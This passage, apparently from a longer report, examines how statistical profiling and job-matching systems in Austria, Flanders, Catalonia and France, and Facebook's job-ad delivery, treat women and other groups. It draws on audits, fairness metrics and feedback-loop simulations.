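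The rebuilt groups are approximate because data protection rules prevented the researchers from getting the AMS trial scores. They instead estimated each person's chances with logistic regressions fitted to the previous year's job seekers, using the same features as AMAS or similar ones. They moved the thresholds from 66% and 25% to 55% and 30% to get groups of about the right size and make-up. The low group then contained 28% of the unemployed, the middle group 59% and the high group 13%.

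They also cite later documentation by Synthesis Forschung that supports the labour minister's account that the published AMAS equation was only an illustration. When a combination of features had fewer than ten earlier cases, AMAS dropped features one at a time until there were enough.

To measure what a programme achieved, the researchers compared people who started it in a given month with similar people who had been unemployed for the same length of time but did not start a programme that month. They matched the two groups on characteristics including age, education, health, family status, up to 15 years of work history, earlier programmes, recent contact with AMS and the local labour market. They then followed both groups for up to five years and counted their unsubsidised work as employees. Matching can correct only for recorded differences, so if advisers chose the most motivated people,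 some of the measured effect may be due to motivation.

The comparison with similar non-participants is necessary because some participants would have found work anyway. Three years after they started, temporary jobs in social enterprises or non-profit projects had raised the share of people in unsubsidised work by 4.4 percentage points in the middle group and 5.6 in the low group. In the middle group, 43.1% of participants had such work, compared with 38.7% of similar people who had not taken part. In the low group, the shares were 24.0% and 18.4%. Taken alone, the participants' figures misleadingly suggest that the programme suits the middle group far better. Eppel and colleagues suspect that AMS based its plan on figures like these, which are easy to read off its own data.

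Days in unsubsidised work over several years give a fuller picture, because people look for work less while they are in a programme and start with a deficit:

| Extra days in unsubsidised work | Middle group, 3 years | Low group, 3 years | Middle group, 5 years | Low group, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training commissioned by AMS | +3 | +4 | +40 | +22 |
| Grants for courses on the open market | +40 | +45 | +64 | +64 |
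| Temporary jobs in social enterprises and projects | −7 | +29 | +27 | +62 |

The five-year figures rest only on people who started in 2014.

Wage subsidies also worked better in the low group, where they raised the share in unsubsidised work after three years by 23.9 percentage points, compared with 18.3 in the middle group. Both figures are too high because they are calculated as if no employer would have hired the person without the subsidy, while an earlier study estimated that 52% would have been hired anyway. Correcting for this would probably strengthen the case for subsidising the low group, since people with better prospects are more likely to be hired without a subsidy.

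Training is the exception. It added more days in work over five years in the middle group than in the low group, and it also raised the share in work after three years by more percentage points. Eppel and colleagues point out that the low group gained slightly more in relative terms, because so few of its members would have found work otherwise. But percentage points are the better measure for an agency that has a fixed number of training places and wants as many people as possible in work, so AMS had a reasonable case for favouring the middle group for training.

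The evaluation did not compare the four programmes with BBEN, the cheaper counselling meant for the low group. AMS hoped that BBEN would achieve similar results for much less money, and these figures don't rule that out. They do contradict the belief that expensive programmes are generally less effective for people with poor prospects.

### Women and returners in the evaluation

Women and men gained about equally from training, course grants and wage subsidies, but temporary jobs in social enterprises helped men somewhat more. Women returning to work after a break did as well as other women after training, and tended to gain more from course grants and wage subsidies. An agency that gave these women less support because of a short work history would therefore be withholding help from people who benefit from it.

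Eppel and colleagues found too few comparable people to split the results for returners by group, so it is still unknown whether returners with low scores gain as much as those with middling scores.

Women were already overrepresented in most programmes. In 2018 they made up 45.2% of people eligible for support, but 50.7% of those in training and 59.2% of those with course grants. Returners made up 8.7% of eligible people and 14.1% of those with course grants.

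The rebuilt groups also suggest that the toy model exaggerates the danger to Austrian women as a whole. In the toy model, care obligations put almost half of all women at the highest level of risk. In the Austrian data, women's share was largest in the middle group, which was to get the most support, while the low group had unusually many people who were older, were in poor health or had little schooling. On average, the plan might have moved money towards women. But an older woman with a health problem and care obligations could still have lost a wage subsidy by falling into the low group, where subsidies worked best.

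### Predicting need and predicting benefit

AMAS estimated how likely a person was to find work. A programme's benefit to that person is a different quantity:

benefit = chance of work with the programme − chance of work without it

People with poor job prospects may gain a lot from a programme or nothing. In the WIFO data, the rebuilt groups were a poor guide to who benefited. Effects varied widely within each group, and education or health may be a better guide. Training, for example, added the most percentage points for people with a medium level of education, and wage subsidies worked better the older the person was. Eppel and colleagues conclude that three groups are too coarse for deciding who gets which support.

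Much research on profiling still concerns need. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses German records to predict how many days a newly registered person will stay unemployed, up to 24 months, and focuses on those expected to be unemployed longest. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) studies a German employment office with a limited number of places. It counts a place as well used if the person really was at risk of long unemployment, whether or not the place helped them.

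An agency can have good reasons to rank by need. It may think that it owes the most help to the people in the worst position, and it can predict need using only records of what happened. Estimating benefit always requires a comparison with somebody else, because nobody can observe the same woman both with and without a course. But ranking by need can send her to a course that does nothing for her, and the agency would not notice if it only checked whether she had been at risk.

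Some researchers have tried to assign programmes by expected benefit. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) cites an early Swiss study in which statistical rules could potentially do better than caseworkers, and a Belgian one in which short decision trees did better than both caseworkers' actual choices and random assignment. The 2025 paper then simulates fairness rules for Swiss programmes.

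Choosing participants by how much they would benefit would not automatically close the gender gap. If temporary jobs in social enterprises help men more, an agency that maximised the total benefit would give men more of those places, even if women were in greater need. The agency would have to decide how much total employment to give up for a smaller gap, a choice that can't be derived from predictions.

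### When decisions become training data

An agency refits its model from time to time, using new records of what happened under its own rule. If the rule withheld support from some people and they did worse as a result, the next model will score them lower, and the rule may withhold support again.

Another round of the toy model illustrates this. When the service assigned places at random, 72% of people with care obligations and little education became long-term unemployed. Under the Austrian-style rule, the women among them get no places, and their rate rises to 80%. A model fitted to the new records would put these women at higher risk than before, although only the help they received has changed.

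The Flemish-style rule creates a different problem. Well-educated people with care obligations have a 60% risk without a place and a 40% risk with one. The 40% is lower than the 50% for people with little education, no care obligations and no place, so a refitted model would rank the well-educated group as safer. They would then lose their places, and their risk would return to 60%. To avoid this, the agency has to record who received help and estimate what would have happened without it.

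Support can also lower a score because it takes time, as in Szabo's imagined agency. Eppel and colleagues found that people in AMS training in Austria were still less likely to be in unsubsidised work after one year than similar people without training, and were clearly more likely only after two. AMAS's short-term outcome covers only seven months, so a woman on a long course would probably count as a failure.

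Support decisions also affect later scores through the person's own record. Someone who misses out on a wage subsidy and stays unemployed has fewer working days on record when she next registers, and so gets a lower score.

Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, simulated such a process over many rounds. AMAS inspired the simulation, but the people in it are artificial. Each has two skills, the first of which is lower on average in a disadvantaged group. Employers see both skills, while the employment service sees only the second and, in one version of its model, which group the person belongs to. The service sorts people by whether their prospects are high or low, then provides help that raises their skills. People with low prospects get help that takes longer and keeps them off the labour market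 for five rounds. The service keeps adding the results to its records and uses them for later predictions.

Scher and colleagues tried several rules, including equal help for everyone, help only for the low group and help only for the high group. They ran each with an unbiased labour market and with one that favoured the advantaged group. The skill gap among job seekers did not grow under any of these rules:

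- **Without group membership in the model**, the gap barely changed. The exception was help only for the high group in a biased labour market, where the gap shrank because the more skilled members of the advantaged group found jobs and left the pool.
- **With group membership in the model**, the gap shrank under every rule, but least when only the high group got help. It never closed completely.

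The model that narrowed the gap also misclassified some people. In the unbiased labour market, between 10% and 20% of the people rated as having low prospects actually had high prospects and received the low rating only because of their group. In the biased market, the share was about twice as large. Leaving group membership out of the model would have prevented these errors, but it would also have prevented most of the reduction in the gap.

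The loop may still be harmful in practice. The simulation assumes that help never lowers anyone's skills, that there are enough jobs for everyone who is skilled enough, and that long unemployment does not put employers off. It also has no middle group, so it did not test the Austrian plan. Scher and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept.

In the Austrian case, real records cover only part of the loop. The WIFO results are evidence that less support leads to worse outcomes, because all four programmes raised employment on average. They cannot show that worse outcomes then lead to lower scores, because no model was used to allocate support in the years they cover.

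Zezulka and Genin leave changes in people's features out of their forecast. They reason that far more people are employed than unemployed, so an agency's past decisions should have little effect on who registers next. This argument is less convincing for people who register repeatedly, because their records contain many of the agency's earlier decisions.

An agency that tests its model only before launch cannot assume that the result will still hold once it starts to act on the scores. Zezulka and Genin cite a result by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso that a model which meets equalised odds when it is trained will almost certainly violate them once it is in use. The help that the agency gives changes who finds work, which in turn changes the model's error rates.

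### What advisers do with a score

In the toy model, the rule alone determines every decision. In Flanders, the score only helps staff decide whom to call. AMS described AMAS as a second opinion, which its advisers could overrule by moving a person up or down.

How much this protects job seekers depends on how often advisers depart from the score and in which cases. Scores matched advisers' judgements in three quarters of AMS's trial cases, but that figure doesn't show how often advisers would override the score. An adviser who disagrees may still leave the computed group in place, because changing it takes time or because they would have to defend the change if it turned out badly. Agreement could also rise once advisers see the score before they form an opinion.

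In the toy model, advisers who override the rule without better information only pull the gap back towards its old level. If they followed the Austrian-style rule for three quarters of job seekers and allocated places at random, as before, among the rest, the gap would be 16 points instead of 17. Under the Flemish-style rule, it would be 6 instead of 4.

Advisers may have better information, such as knowing that a woman's mother has agreed to look after her child. But Zezulka and Genin cite studies from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany in which the existing assignment of people to programmes worked about as well as random assignment. Caseworkers may have known their clients well and still had little way of knowing which programme would help them.

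The effect of a correction also depends on its direction. AMS advisers tended to make pessimistic corrections in the trial. In Flanders, such a correction would get someone an earlier call. Under the Austrian plan, a woman whom the adviser moved from the high group to the middle one would get more support, but a woman moved from the middle group to the low one would lose access to expensive programmes.

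## What audits of job-seeker scoring systems found

The scores advisers start from are wrong for many job seekers. To find out whether they are wrong more often for women, an auditor has to compare predictions with later employment for each sex, which requires records that agencies seldom share. Researchers have compared scores with outcomes for systems in Austria, Flanders and Catalonia, but not always separately for women and men.

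| System | Status | What the researchers had | Results by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria: AMAS model for young adults | Piloted, then stopped; rebuilt by the researchers | Published weights, and survey and register data on 678 people | Yes |
| Flanders: machine-learning model | Gradually replacing an older rule | The agency's own scores and the later work histories of 288,765 people | Main results compare people by origin |
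| Catalonia: rule-based system | In use | The agency's own scores and records of about 85,000 people | Only for the researchers' new models, and only for people over 45 |

### The AMAS model for young adults

Achterhold and colleagues had no access to AMAS, so they rebuilt its model for young adults from documentation that the developers published in 2020. That documentation includes odds ratios for people under 25, which an analyst can convert into weights, so the equation printed in 2018 is not the only one publicly available.

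The data came from a survey of 1,246 people aged 18 to 28 who registered as job seekers in Vienna between April and September 2014. Interviewers spoke to them soon after they registered and again a year later, and the researchers also had their administrative records. Achterhold and colleagues kept the 678 people under 25. They fit their own models on data from 70% of them and tested every model on the remaining 30%, about 204 people. Szabo's sample of young Viennese job seekers probably comes from the same survey, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

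The researchers had to approximate some features. For health, they used a survey question about problems in daily life. For care obligations, they used the number of children but, like AMAS, counted it only for women, even though the survey also recorded men's children.

At AMS's threshold of 66%, the rebuilt model classified 67% of the test group correctly. Of the people it rated as likely to find work, 50% did so, compared with 73% in the developers' documentation. Only 15% of the people who found work had been rated as likely to do so (the model's recall). The other 85% were misclassified and would have stayed in the group that AMS meant to support.

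An accuracy of 67% is about what a model would achieve by rating nobody as likely to find enough work, since only about a third of the test group found it. A new logistic regression, fitted to the rest of the sample, did slightly better, with 69% accuracy, 55% precision and 31% recall.

According to a note in the article, the researchers converted the odds ratios into weights with base-10 logarithms, but the logistic formula needs natural ones. The note is probably a mistake. The weight of 1.10 for vocational school corresponds to odds three times as high if it is a natural logarithm, but an implausible 12.6 times as high if it is a base-10 one. If the researchers had used base 10, every score would be too close to 50% and too few people would have passed the threshold.

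### Why more women passed the threshold

Women in the test group found work more often than men, by 9 percentage points. The rebuilt model widened the difference to 19 points, in the sense that it rated a much larger share of women than of men as likely to find work. Achterhold and colleagues published rates and not head counts, but the following approximate numbers fit their rates closely:

| | Women | Men |
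|---|---|---|
| Test group | 84 | 120 |
| Found work | 32 | 35 |
| Stayed out of work | 52 | 85 |
| Rated likely to find work | 18 | 2 |
| of these, found work | 8 | 2 |
| of these, stayed out of work (missed cases) | 10 | 0 |

The rate of missed cases was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. Under AMS's plan for the high group, about ten women and hardly any men who needed help would have gone without most of it.

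Critics of AMAS had mostly objected to the weight of −0.14 for women in the 2018 equation, which lowers women's scores. But in the equation for young adults, the weight for women is +0.20, which can lift a woman into the high group and so deny her support she needs.

A weight of 0.20 can have a large effect because so few people come near the threshold. A man whose features add up to 0.60 scores 65% and stays in the middle group. A woman with the same features has a sum of 0.80 and scores 69%, which puts her in the high group. If many people share this profile, this four-point difference separates nearly all the women from nearly all the men.

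The old weights are not the only cause, since the regression that the researchers fitted to the sample itself widened the gap further, to 30 points. Women in that sample did find work more often. The regression's rate of missed cases was 23 points higher for women than for men.

The equation subtracts 1.05 for care obligations, so a young woman with a child ends up 0.85 below a man with the same features, compared with 0.29 in the 2018 equation. If the woman in the example had a child, her score would fall from 69% to 44%. Even with the most favourable value of every other feature, a mother could not score above about 57%. The data must therefore have recorded all 18 women in the high group, including the ten missed cases, as childless. Mothers under 25 would have kept access to support, whatever their real prospects.

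The model overrates some childless women but might underrate some mothers. An audit of women as a single group would show only that the model overrates them, and Achterhold and colleagues did not report results for mothers separately.

### What the Viennese sample can support

The results by gender depend on about 20 people with high scores. If 10 of 52 women were missed cases, the true rate among similar women could plausibly be from one in ten to one in three. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

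The low precision is better supported. Ten of 20 ratings were correct, and chance alone could almost explain the shortfall from 73%. But Achterhold and colleagues got similar scores when they applied the rebuilt model to all 678 people, which is a fair test because nobody had fitted the published weights to this sample. The test would put roughly 70 people above the threshold, and with that many, a true precision of 73% would be unlikely to produce a result near 50%.

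Support from AMS complicates the comparison. About 28% of the sample had taken part in an AMS programme in the four years before the first interview. With these people excluded, precision was 48%, recall 22% and accuracy 62%, so the model did no better overall. The researchers could not correct for help people received after they registered, so some of the young women may have found work because of the extra support AMS gives women.

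Achterhold and colleagues also suggest that the women may have taken more short-term jobs. A job that ends after 90 days counts as a success in this outcome even if the woman is unemployed again the next week.

Most importantly, the sample includes no one over 24. Most people that age have not yet had children, so the child penalty has had little time to shorten women's work histories. The result is weak evidence about a 38-year-old woman returning to work after several years at home, whom AMAS would have scored with a different equation. But it does show that critics could not infer the direction of the bias in all 96 equations from the sign of one weight in one of them.

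The rebuilt model also leaves out the table from which AMAS seems to have taken its scores, and the advisers who could overrule those scores. According to slides by AMS (2020), a fixed rule could assign some people, such as young people, to a group instead of the score. The study is therefore good evidence about the published equation but weaker evidence about what would have happened to young women at an Austrian job centre.

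### Flanders: equal accuracy, unequal errors

The Flemish researchers had much better access. In *Wat het beleid aanbiedt aan wie* (2018), a report for the Flemish labour minister, Desiere, Van Landeghem and Struyven thank the employment service, VDAB, for sharing the model's results while it was still developing the model. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers* (2020), Desiere and Struyven then compared the scores with what happened to the job seekers.

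Struyven's 2020 slides, *The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence*, describe the model, which predicts whether a person will work for at least 28 days within six months. It uses work experience, earlier unemployment, education, languages, age and activity on VDAB's website, such as updating a CV. The test covered everyone who newly registered in 2016.

The researchers compared three ways of labelling 33.8% of people as high-risk: by lottery, by choosing everyone with little schooling, and by choosing everyone whose chance of finding work was below 45% according to the model.

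| | Lottery | Little schooling | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified, all | 50.2% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Correctly classified, Belgian origin | 51.5% | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| Correctly classified, foreign origin | 45.8% | 51.5% | 66.0% |
| False alarms among job finders, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| False alarms among job finders, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Ratio of false alarms, foreign to Belgian | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.63 |

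The model was about equally accurate for people of foreign origin and for other job seekers. But among those who went on to find work, people of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely as the others to have been labeled high-risk. Desiere and Struyven call this discrimination and describe a trade-off between accuracy and equity.

The ratio doesn't show that the model produced fewer false alarms than the schooling rule in both groups. The ratio rose because false alarms fell much more for people of Belgian origin. An agency that kept the schooling rule for its lower ratio would wrongly label more people of foreign origin.

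The ratio also covers only false alarms, but the published percentages allow a rough estimate of the missed cases. The lottery's accuracy in each group implies that about 45% of people of Belgian origin and 63% of people of foreign origin did not find enough work. Combined with the model's accuracy and false alarms, these shares suggest that the model missed nearly six in ten of these people in the Belgian-origin group and about three in ten in the foreign-origin group.

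VDAB calls the people it scores as highest risk first, so people whose risk it misses wait longer for help. This happened more often to people of Belgian origin. Being wrongly flagged as high risk does little harm to the group it happens to more often if the call mainly brings help, but it is a burden if the call mainly brings checks on whether people are looking for work. Struyven makes a similar point about support and monitoring.

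The result also depends on the threshold. If VDAB set it very low, the model would label few people as high-risk, and most of them would be of foreign origin. Accuracy would fall and the ratio would rise. At other thresholds, the model could match the schooling rule on one of the two measures and do better on the other. The ratio of 2.6 therefore describes the model at only one threshold.

Struyven lists gender among the sensitive characteristics in the research, but the results in the slides and the article's abstract concern origin, so they don't show whether the model treats women fairly. The German researchers found that their own models were equally accurate for women and men. The figures for origin show why equal accuracy would not be enough, because two groups can have the same overall error rate even when people in one group miss out on help much more often.

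### Catalonia: rules that ignore career breaks

Catalonia's employment service scores job seekers using points that officials chose by judgement. *From rules to forests* (Junquera and Kern, 2025) compared this system with statistical models, using the service's records of 292,725 unemployment spells and the scores its rules had given to some of the people unemployed in 2022.

The rules assign each person to a group, which determines the first kind of help they get, and give them an employability score from 0 to 139. The score adds up points for items such as education, languages, digital skills and willingness to learn, and sex is not one of the items. More than 60 months of regular work earns 10 points, the same amount in the desired occupation earns another 10, and a driving licence also earns 10.

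The points system deducts nothing for earlier unemployment or time out of the labour market. As far as the list of points shows, a woman who worked in an office for six years and then spent five years at home would still get full points for experience. AMAS covered only the past four years, so it would have recorded no working days for her unless it treated part of her time at home as employment. Someone with only a few months of work in total would do badly under both systems.

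Ignoring breaks seems to make the Catalan rules poor at predicting who will be unemployed for a year or more. On 11,082 unemployment spells that the service had scored in 2022, the rules had an AUC of 0.593, compared with 0.646 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.735 for a random forest. Guessing gives 0.5. Caseworkers also seem to have doubted the rules, since they changed the computed group in 20% of cases, according to a 2017 evaluation that Junquera and Kern cite.

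The statistical models were also better calibrated. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 people a 30% risk of long-term unemployment, about 30 of them become long-term unemployed. The random forest's probabilities were wrong by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 22.3 for the employability score when the researchers read it as a probability. That comparison is a little unfair, because officials never designed the score as a probability. But calibration matters for any agency that applies a fixed threshold, since a model that overstates women's risk by ten points would move many of them across it.

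The random forest's advantage came partly from information that the rules leave out. Its most important features included the time since a person's last spell of unemployment, the time since the start of the last job, and the number of earlier spells of unemployment. The models also used the number and length of inactive periods, which in these records include parental leave and most interruptions for family care. A service that replaced its rules with such a model would predict better but would also start scoring people on breaks that are more common among mothers. Junquera and Kern do not report how much these features change women's scores.

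The outcome has the weakness described earlier for long-term unemployment. If a woman suspends her registration because of family obligations and is not open to job offers, she is recorded as inactive and no longer as unemployed.

Junquera and Kern did not carry out a full fairness evaluation, and they say that one is still needed. They did test their new models on people over 45, and on women over 45, because the service gives these groups priority. They give no separate figures for older men, but subtracting the women from the total gives a good approximation:

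| Model | Missed cases, older women | Missed cases, older men | False alarms, older women | False alarms, older men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15% | 20% | 53% | 49% |
| Random forest | 16% | 19% | 45% | 49% |
| Gradient boosting | 21% | 26% | 37% | 38% |

Missed cases are measured as a share of people who became long-term unemployed, and false alarms as a share of those who did not. All three models missed older women less often than older men. Logistic regression did so partly because it labelled more women as high-risk, including many who did not become long-term unemployed. The random forest made fewer errors of both kinds for women.

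These figures come from more than 20,000 spells, so chance affects them much less than it does the Vienna figures. They are reassuring for older women, but they leave out women in their thirties, who are more likely to have just returned from parental leave. Junquera and Kern did not publish the same breakdown for the existing rules, so the study doesn't show whether women would gain or lose if Catalonia switched to a model.

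### Accuracy figures from other countries

For most other systems, the figures researchers cite measure overall performance and do not separate women from men. Junquera and Kern collected published results for statistical profiling, which put accuracy at about 70% in the Netherlands, over 60% in Denmark and between 70% and 86% in Ireland. According to Van Landeghem and colleagues, the Minnesota study in which mothers had worse chances of re-employment helped inspire the Dutch model, so its designers had evidence that having children matters differently for women's job prospects than for men's.

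Ranking countries by these accuracy figures would be misleading. Austria's figure of 80% to 85% almost certainly comes from AMS's hit rates, which leave out the large middle group. A British trial model that never went into use was 88.9% accurate, but it identified only 32% of the people who became long-term unemployed, and only a third of the people it flagged became long-term unemployed. Its accuracy was high because few people became long-term unemployed.

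American evaluators use a measure that takes the base rate into account. Van Landeghem and colleagues give the formula as

effectiveness = 1 − (100 − *y*) / (100 − *x*)

where *x* is the percentage of all claimants who use up their benefits and *y* is the percentage among those with the highest scores. A lottery gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. In the last large comparison of state models, the best reached about 0.25 and the worst were below 0.1. In a state where 40% of claimants use up their benefits, a result of 0.25 means that 55% of the people with the highest scores do so, and a result of 0.1 means 46%.

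Such weak predictions limit how much good a model can do, but the model can still produce a large gender gap. In Vienna, one model was barely more accurate than rating nobody as likely to find work, yet it rated women and men very differently.

Junquera and Kern cite two studies in which caseworkers identified substantially fewer of the people at risk than a statistical model did. An audit that finds a gender gap in a model's errors therefore cannot show that the model made things worse for women unless it compares that gap with the one in caseworkers' errors. None of the tests described here made that comparison.

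The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to predict faulty claims for temporary parental benefit, which is paid to parents who stay home with a sick child, and to choose which claims its staff should investigate. In 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model flagged women more often than men, and Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using it. When parents share care unequally, the parent who makes more claims also has more chances of being investigated. Because the model predicted faulty claims rather than employment, the case is not evidence about how models score job seekers.

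### Data the auditors lacked

Outsiders can examine a system properly only if the agency lets them. Without the real scores, an auditor can easily test a simplified equation and mistake its faults for those of the system. The Flemish and Catalan services shared their scores, while Achterhold and colleagues had to rely on published weights and a survey that happened to cover the right people. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm*, which summarises a study of AMAS, recommends making systems and data transparent enough to evaluate comprehensively, and giving job seekers rights of access and objection.

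Information about children was even scarcer. The Viennese survey had it, but the researchers could use it only for women in the AMAS equation. The Catalan records show some interruptions for family care, but the list of features doesn't include the number or ages of children. Struyven's list of the Flemish data doesn't mention children either. Without this information, an auditor can compare women with men but can't compare mothers with fathers.

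None of these tests measured how an agency's use of scores affected women. The Viennese job seekers registered in 2014, years before AMAS existed. The Flemish test used the model's January 2018 version to score people who had registered in 2016, so that version could not have influenced how VDAB treated them at the time.

The Catalan system was in use during the test, so its scores could affect the outcomes they were tested against. Suppose it labels 100 women as high-risk, and 60 of them would stay unemployed for a year without help. If a good programme gets 20 of the 60 into work, an auditor will count 60 false alarms instead of 40, and the help will make the system look less accurate. To avoid this, Junquera and Kern removed everyone who had joined a programme. That made the comparison of predictions fairer, but it excluded the women whose lives the system was most likely to have changed.

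## What audits of job-matching and hiring systems found

The models that employment services use to predict unemployment learn from what happened to each person, while job-matching systems learn from whether pairing a person with a vacancy led to a hire, a click or nothing. A job-matching system scores each new pair and uses the scores to rank vacancies for a job seeker or candidates for a recruiter. A woman can lose out if the system places a well-paid job far down her list or places her far down a recruiter's list.

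A hire combines two people's decisions. Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, write its probability as

chance of a hire = chance that the person applies × chance that the employer takes an applicant

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are equally qualified for a job. If 100 of the women and 200 of the men apply, and employers hire 10% of the female applicants and 20% of the male ones, 10 women and 40 men get the job. A model trained on these hires rates men as four times as likely to be a match. The applicants' and employers' choices each account for a factor of two, but the hiring records show only their combined effect. Training on clicks instead of hires leaves out the employers' choices, but people can click only on vacancies that the platform has chosen to show them.

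The best-known example is a CV-screening model that Amazon built for its own recruiters and later abandoned. The journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported in 2018 that it had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026).

### The French job recommender

Bied and colleagues audited MUSE, a recommender that researchers developed with the French public employment service. The service was not using it to advise anyone. The data cover 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million vacancies in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region from 2019 to mid-2022. The researchers trained MUSE on 241,715 hires and tested it on another 44,277.

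MUSE first picks 1,000 vacancies for each person and then ranks them with a neural network. It uses search criteria, skills, the text of the CV, past unemployment and the number of children, but not gender. In the test data, the job a person got was among the top 20 recommendations for 36.6% of women and 33.3% of men. MUSE works slightly better for women by this measure, perhaps because they more often choose jobs close to home, which makes their choices easier to predict.

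That measure doesn't show whether the recommended jobs are any good, so the researchers compared the top recommendation for women with the top one for men among 358,682 people registered in one week of 2022. They did this to see how much of the difference came from people's qualifications and what they had asked for, including pay, occupation, hours and commuting time.

Such a comparison needs women and men with similar search profiles. A model could guess a person's gender from the profile with about 88% accuracy, so the researchers dropped everyone whose gender was almost certain from it. This removed 35% of the sample, presumably including many people looking for work in the most segregated occupations. For the rest, they predicted the features of the recommended job from the search profile, predicted the person's gender from the same profile, and estimated the gap from what the predictions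 had missed:

wage − predicted wage = gap × (woman − predicted chance of being a woman) + noise

The table shows women's top recommendation compared with men's.

| | Everyone | Comparable people | Comparable people, after accounting for search profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Hours per week | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Permanent contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
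| Executive job | −0.4 points | −0.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Male-dominated occupation | −41 points | −22 points | −3 points |
| Distance from home | −0.5 km | −0.2 km | +0.4 km |

An occupation counts as male-dominated if women make up less than 20% of the people looking for work in it.

Bied and colleagues write that search criteria and qualifications leave 17% of the wage gap unexplained. They get that figure by dividing the gap in the last column by the gap among everyone. Dividing by the gap among comparable people is fairer and leaves about a quarter unexplained.

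The size of the remaining gaps also depends on the statistical method. The table uses random forests for the predictions. With XGBoost, the remaining gaps were roughly three times as large, at 1.0% in wages, one hour a week, and 11 percentage points in male-dominated occupations. The researchers call their results robust, but this applies much more to the direction of the gaps in the table than to their size. Women with the same search profile as men were recommended somewhat worse-paid jobs with shorter hours, and the profile may explain most of the wage gap or less than half of it, depending on the method.

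### Copying the gap or widening it

The researchers then compared the recommendations with the jobs people took. Both columns show the gap between comparable women and men after accounting for the search profile.

| | Jobs people took | Jobs MUSE put first for the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | −1.0% | −0.5% |
| Hours per week | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Permanent contract | −3.4 points | −2.7 points |
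| Male-dominated occupation | −14.1 points | −5.8 points |
| Distance from home | −1.7 km | +0.5 km |

MUSE therefore reproduced the gaps in pay and contracts and somewhat narrowed those in hours and occupation. The differences in pay and contracts between the two columns are small enough to be due to chance.

Distance is the exception. Women took jobs closer to home than comparable men did, but MUSE recommended slightly more distant jobs to women than to men. Bied and colleagues treat this difference as minor, though it could matter to a mother who has to pick up her child before the nursery closes.

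The comparison covers only people who found a job, and only the part of the gap that remains after accounting for what they asked for. It can't show whether the 41-point gap in male-dominated occupations among all job seekers is wider or narrower than the gap in actual hiring. Nobody was using the system, so the comparison also can't show whether women would have applied for different jobs if they had seen the recommendations.

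For 12,515 people, the researchers could also see applications. The gaps in applications were almost the same as in hires: 1.2% in wages, 1.2 hours a week, and 14.2 points in male-dominated occupations. Most of the difference therefore arose before any recruiter made a choice. But everyone in this group eventually got a job, so the figures leave out women whom every employer turned down.

### Whether to honour gendered preferences

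If women and men apply for different jobs, a recommender that follows their applications may be working as intended when it shows them different jobs. Bied and colleagues cite economic research in which women, on average, gave up more pay than men for a shorter commute. If a service recommends distant jobs to a woman who wants to work near her child's school, and she ignores them, its advice has become less useful to her without narrowing any gap.

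The opposing argument is that applications are not a pure record of what people want. In the researchers' model, a person applies if

value of the job − value of staying as they are ≥ cost of applying / expected chance of getting it

Suppose a woman and a man both value a job at 10 more than staying put, and applying takes effort equivalent to 2 for each of them. The man thinks he has a 50% chance of getting the job, so his expected gain is 5, which exceeds the effort, and he applies. The woman has seen employers reject mothers and expects a 10% chance, so her expected gain is only 1, and she does not apply. They want the job equally, but a model trained on their applications would predict that women are not interested in it.

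Preferences can also result from constraints. A mother may ask for 20 hours a week because the nursery closes at noon. Bied and colleagues accept that a policymaker might think it unfair for an algorithm to pass on differences caused by social norms, and might then demand equal recommendations. Other researchers they cite object that demanding equality ignores legitimate links between gender and what people want.

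Whether a woman stated the preference herself seems to matter. Showing her part-time jobs follows her request if she entered "20 hours", whatever her reason. But if she left the hours open and is shown part-time jobs because other women with two children took them, the system has selected part-time work for her. MUSE could make such a selection because it uses the number of children, which the researchers did not count as part of the search profile.

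MUSE also served women's stated wishes less well than men's. The researchers checked each top recommendation against five of the person's criteria: location, occupation, wage, contract and hours. On average, women's recommendations met 0.14 fewer criteria than men's, or about one fewer for every seven women. The gap was smaller among women and men with similar profiles, but it remained. Differences in the jobs women and men want therefore do not fully justify the system's recommendations.

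### Job advertisements on Facebook

Advertising platforms make the same argument about interest, but the people concerned may never have told the platform what work they want. When an advertiser pays to show a vacancy, the platform holds an automatic auction for each chance to show somebody an advertisement. On Meta's platforms, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain, the highest total value wins:

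total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

A small difference in predicted interest can therefore lead a platform to show an advertisement almost entirely to one sex. Suppose a garage bids €1 to advertise for a mechanic, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 0.5% of women will click. If quality scores are zero and the rival advertisement is worth €0.01, the garage wins every auction for a man (€0.02) and loses every auction for a woman (€0.005), so even the women who would have clicked never see the advertisement.

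Auditors can test for this by buying advertisements themselves. They run them without choosing a gender and check whom the platform shows them to. The campaign group Global Witness did so with real vacancies in the United Kingdom:

| Job advertised | Share of viewers |
|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Psychologist | 77% women |
| Pilot | 75% men |

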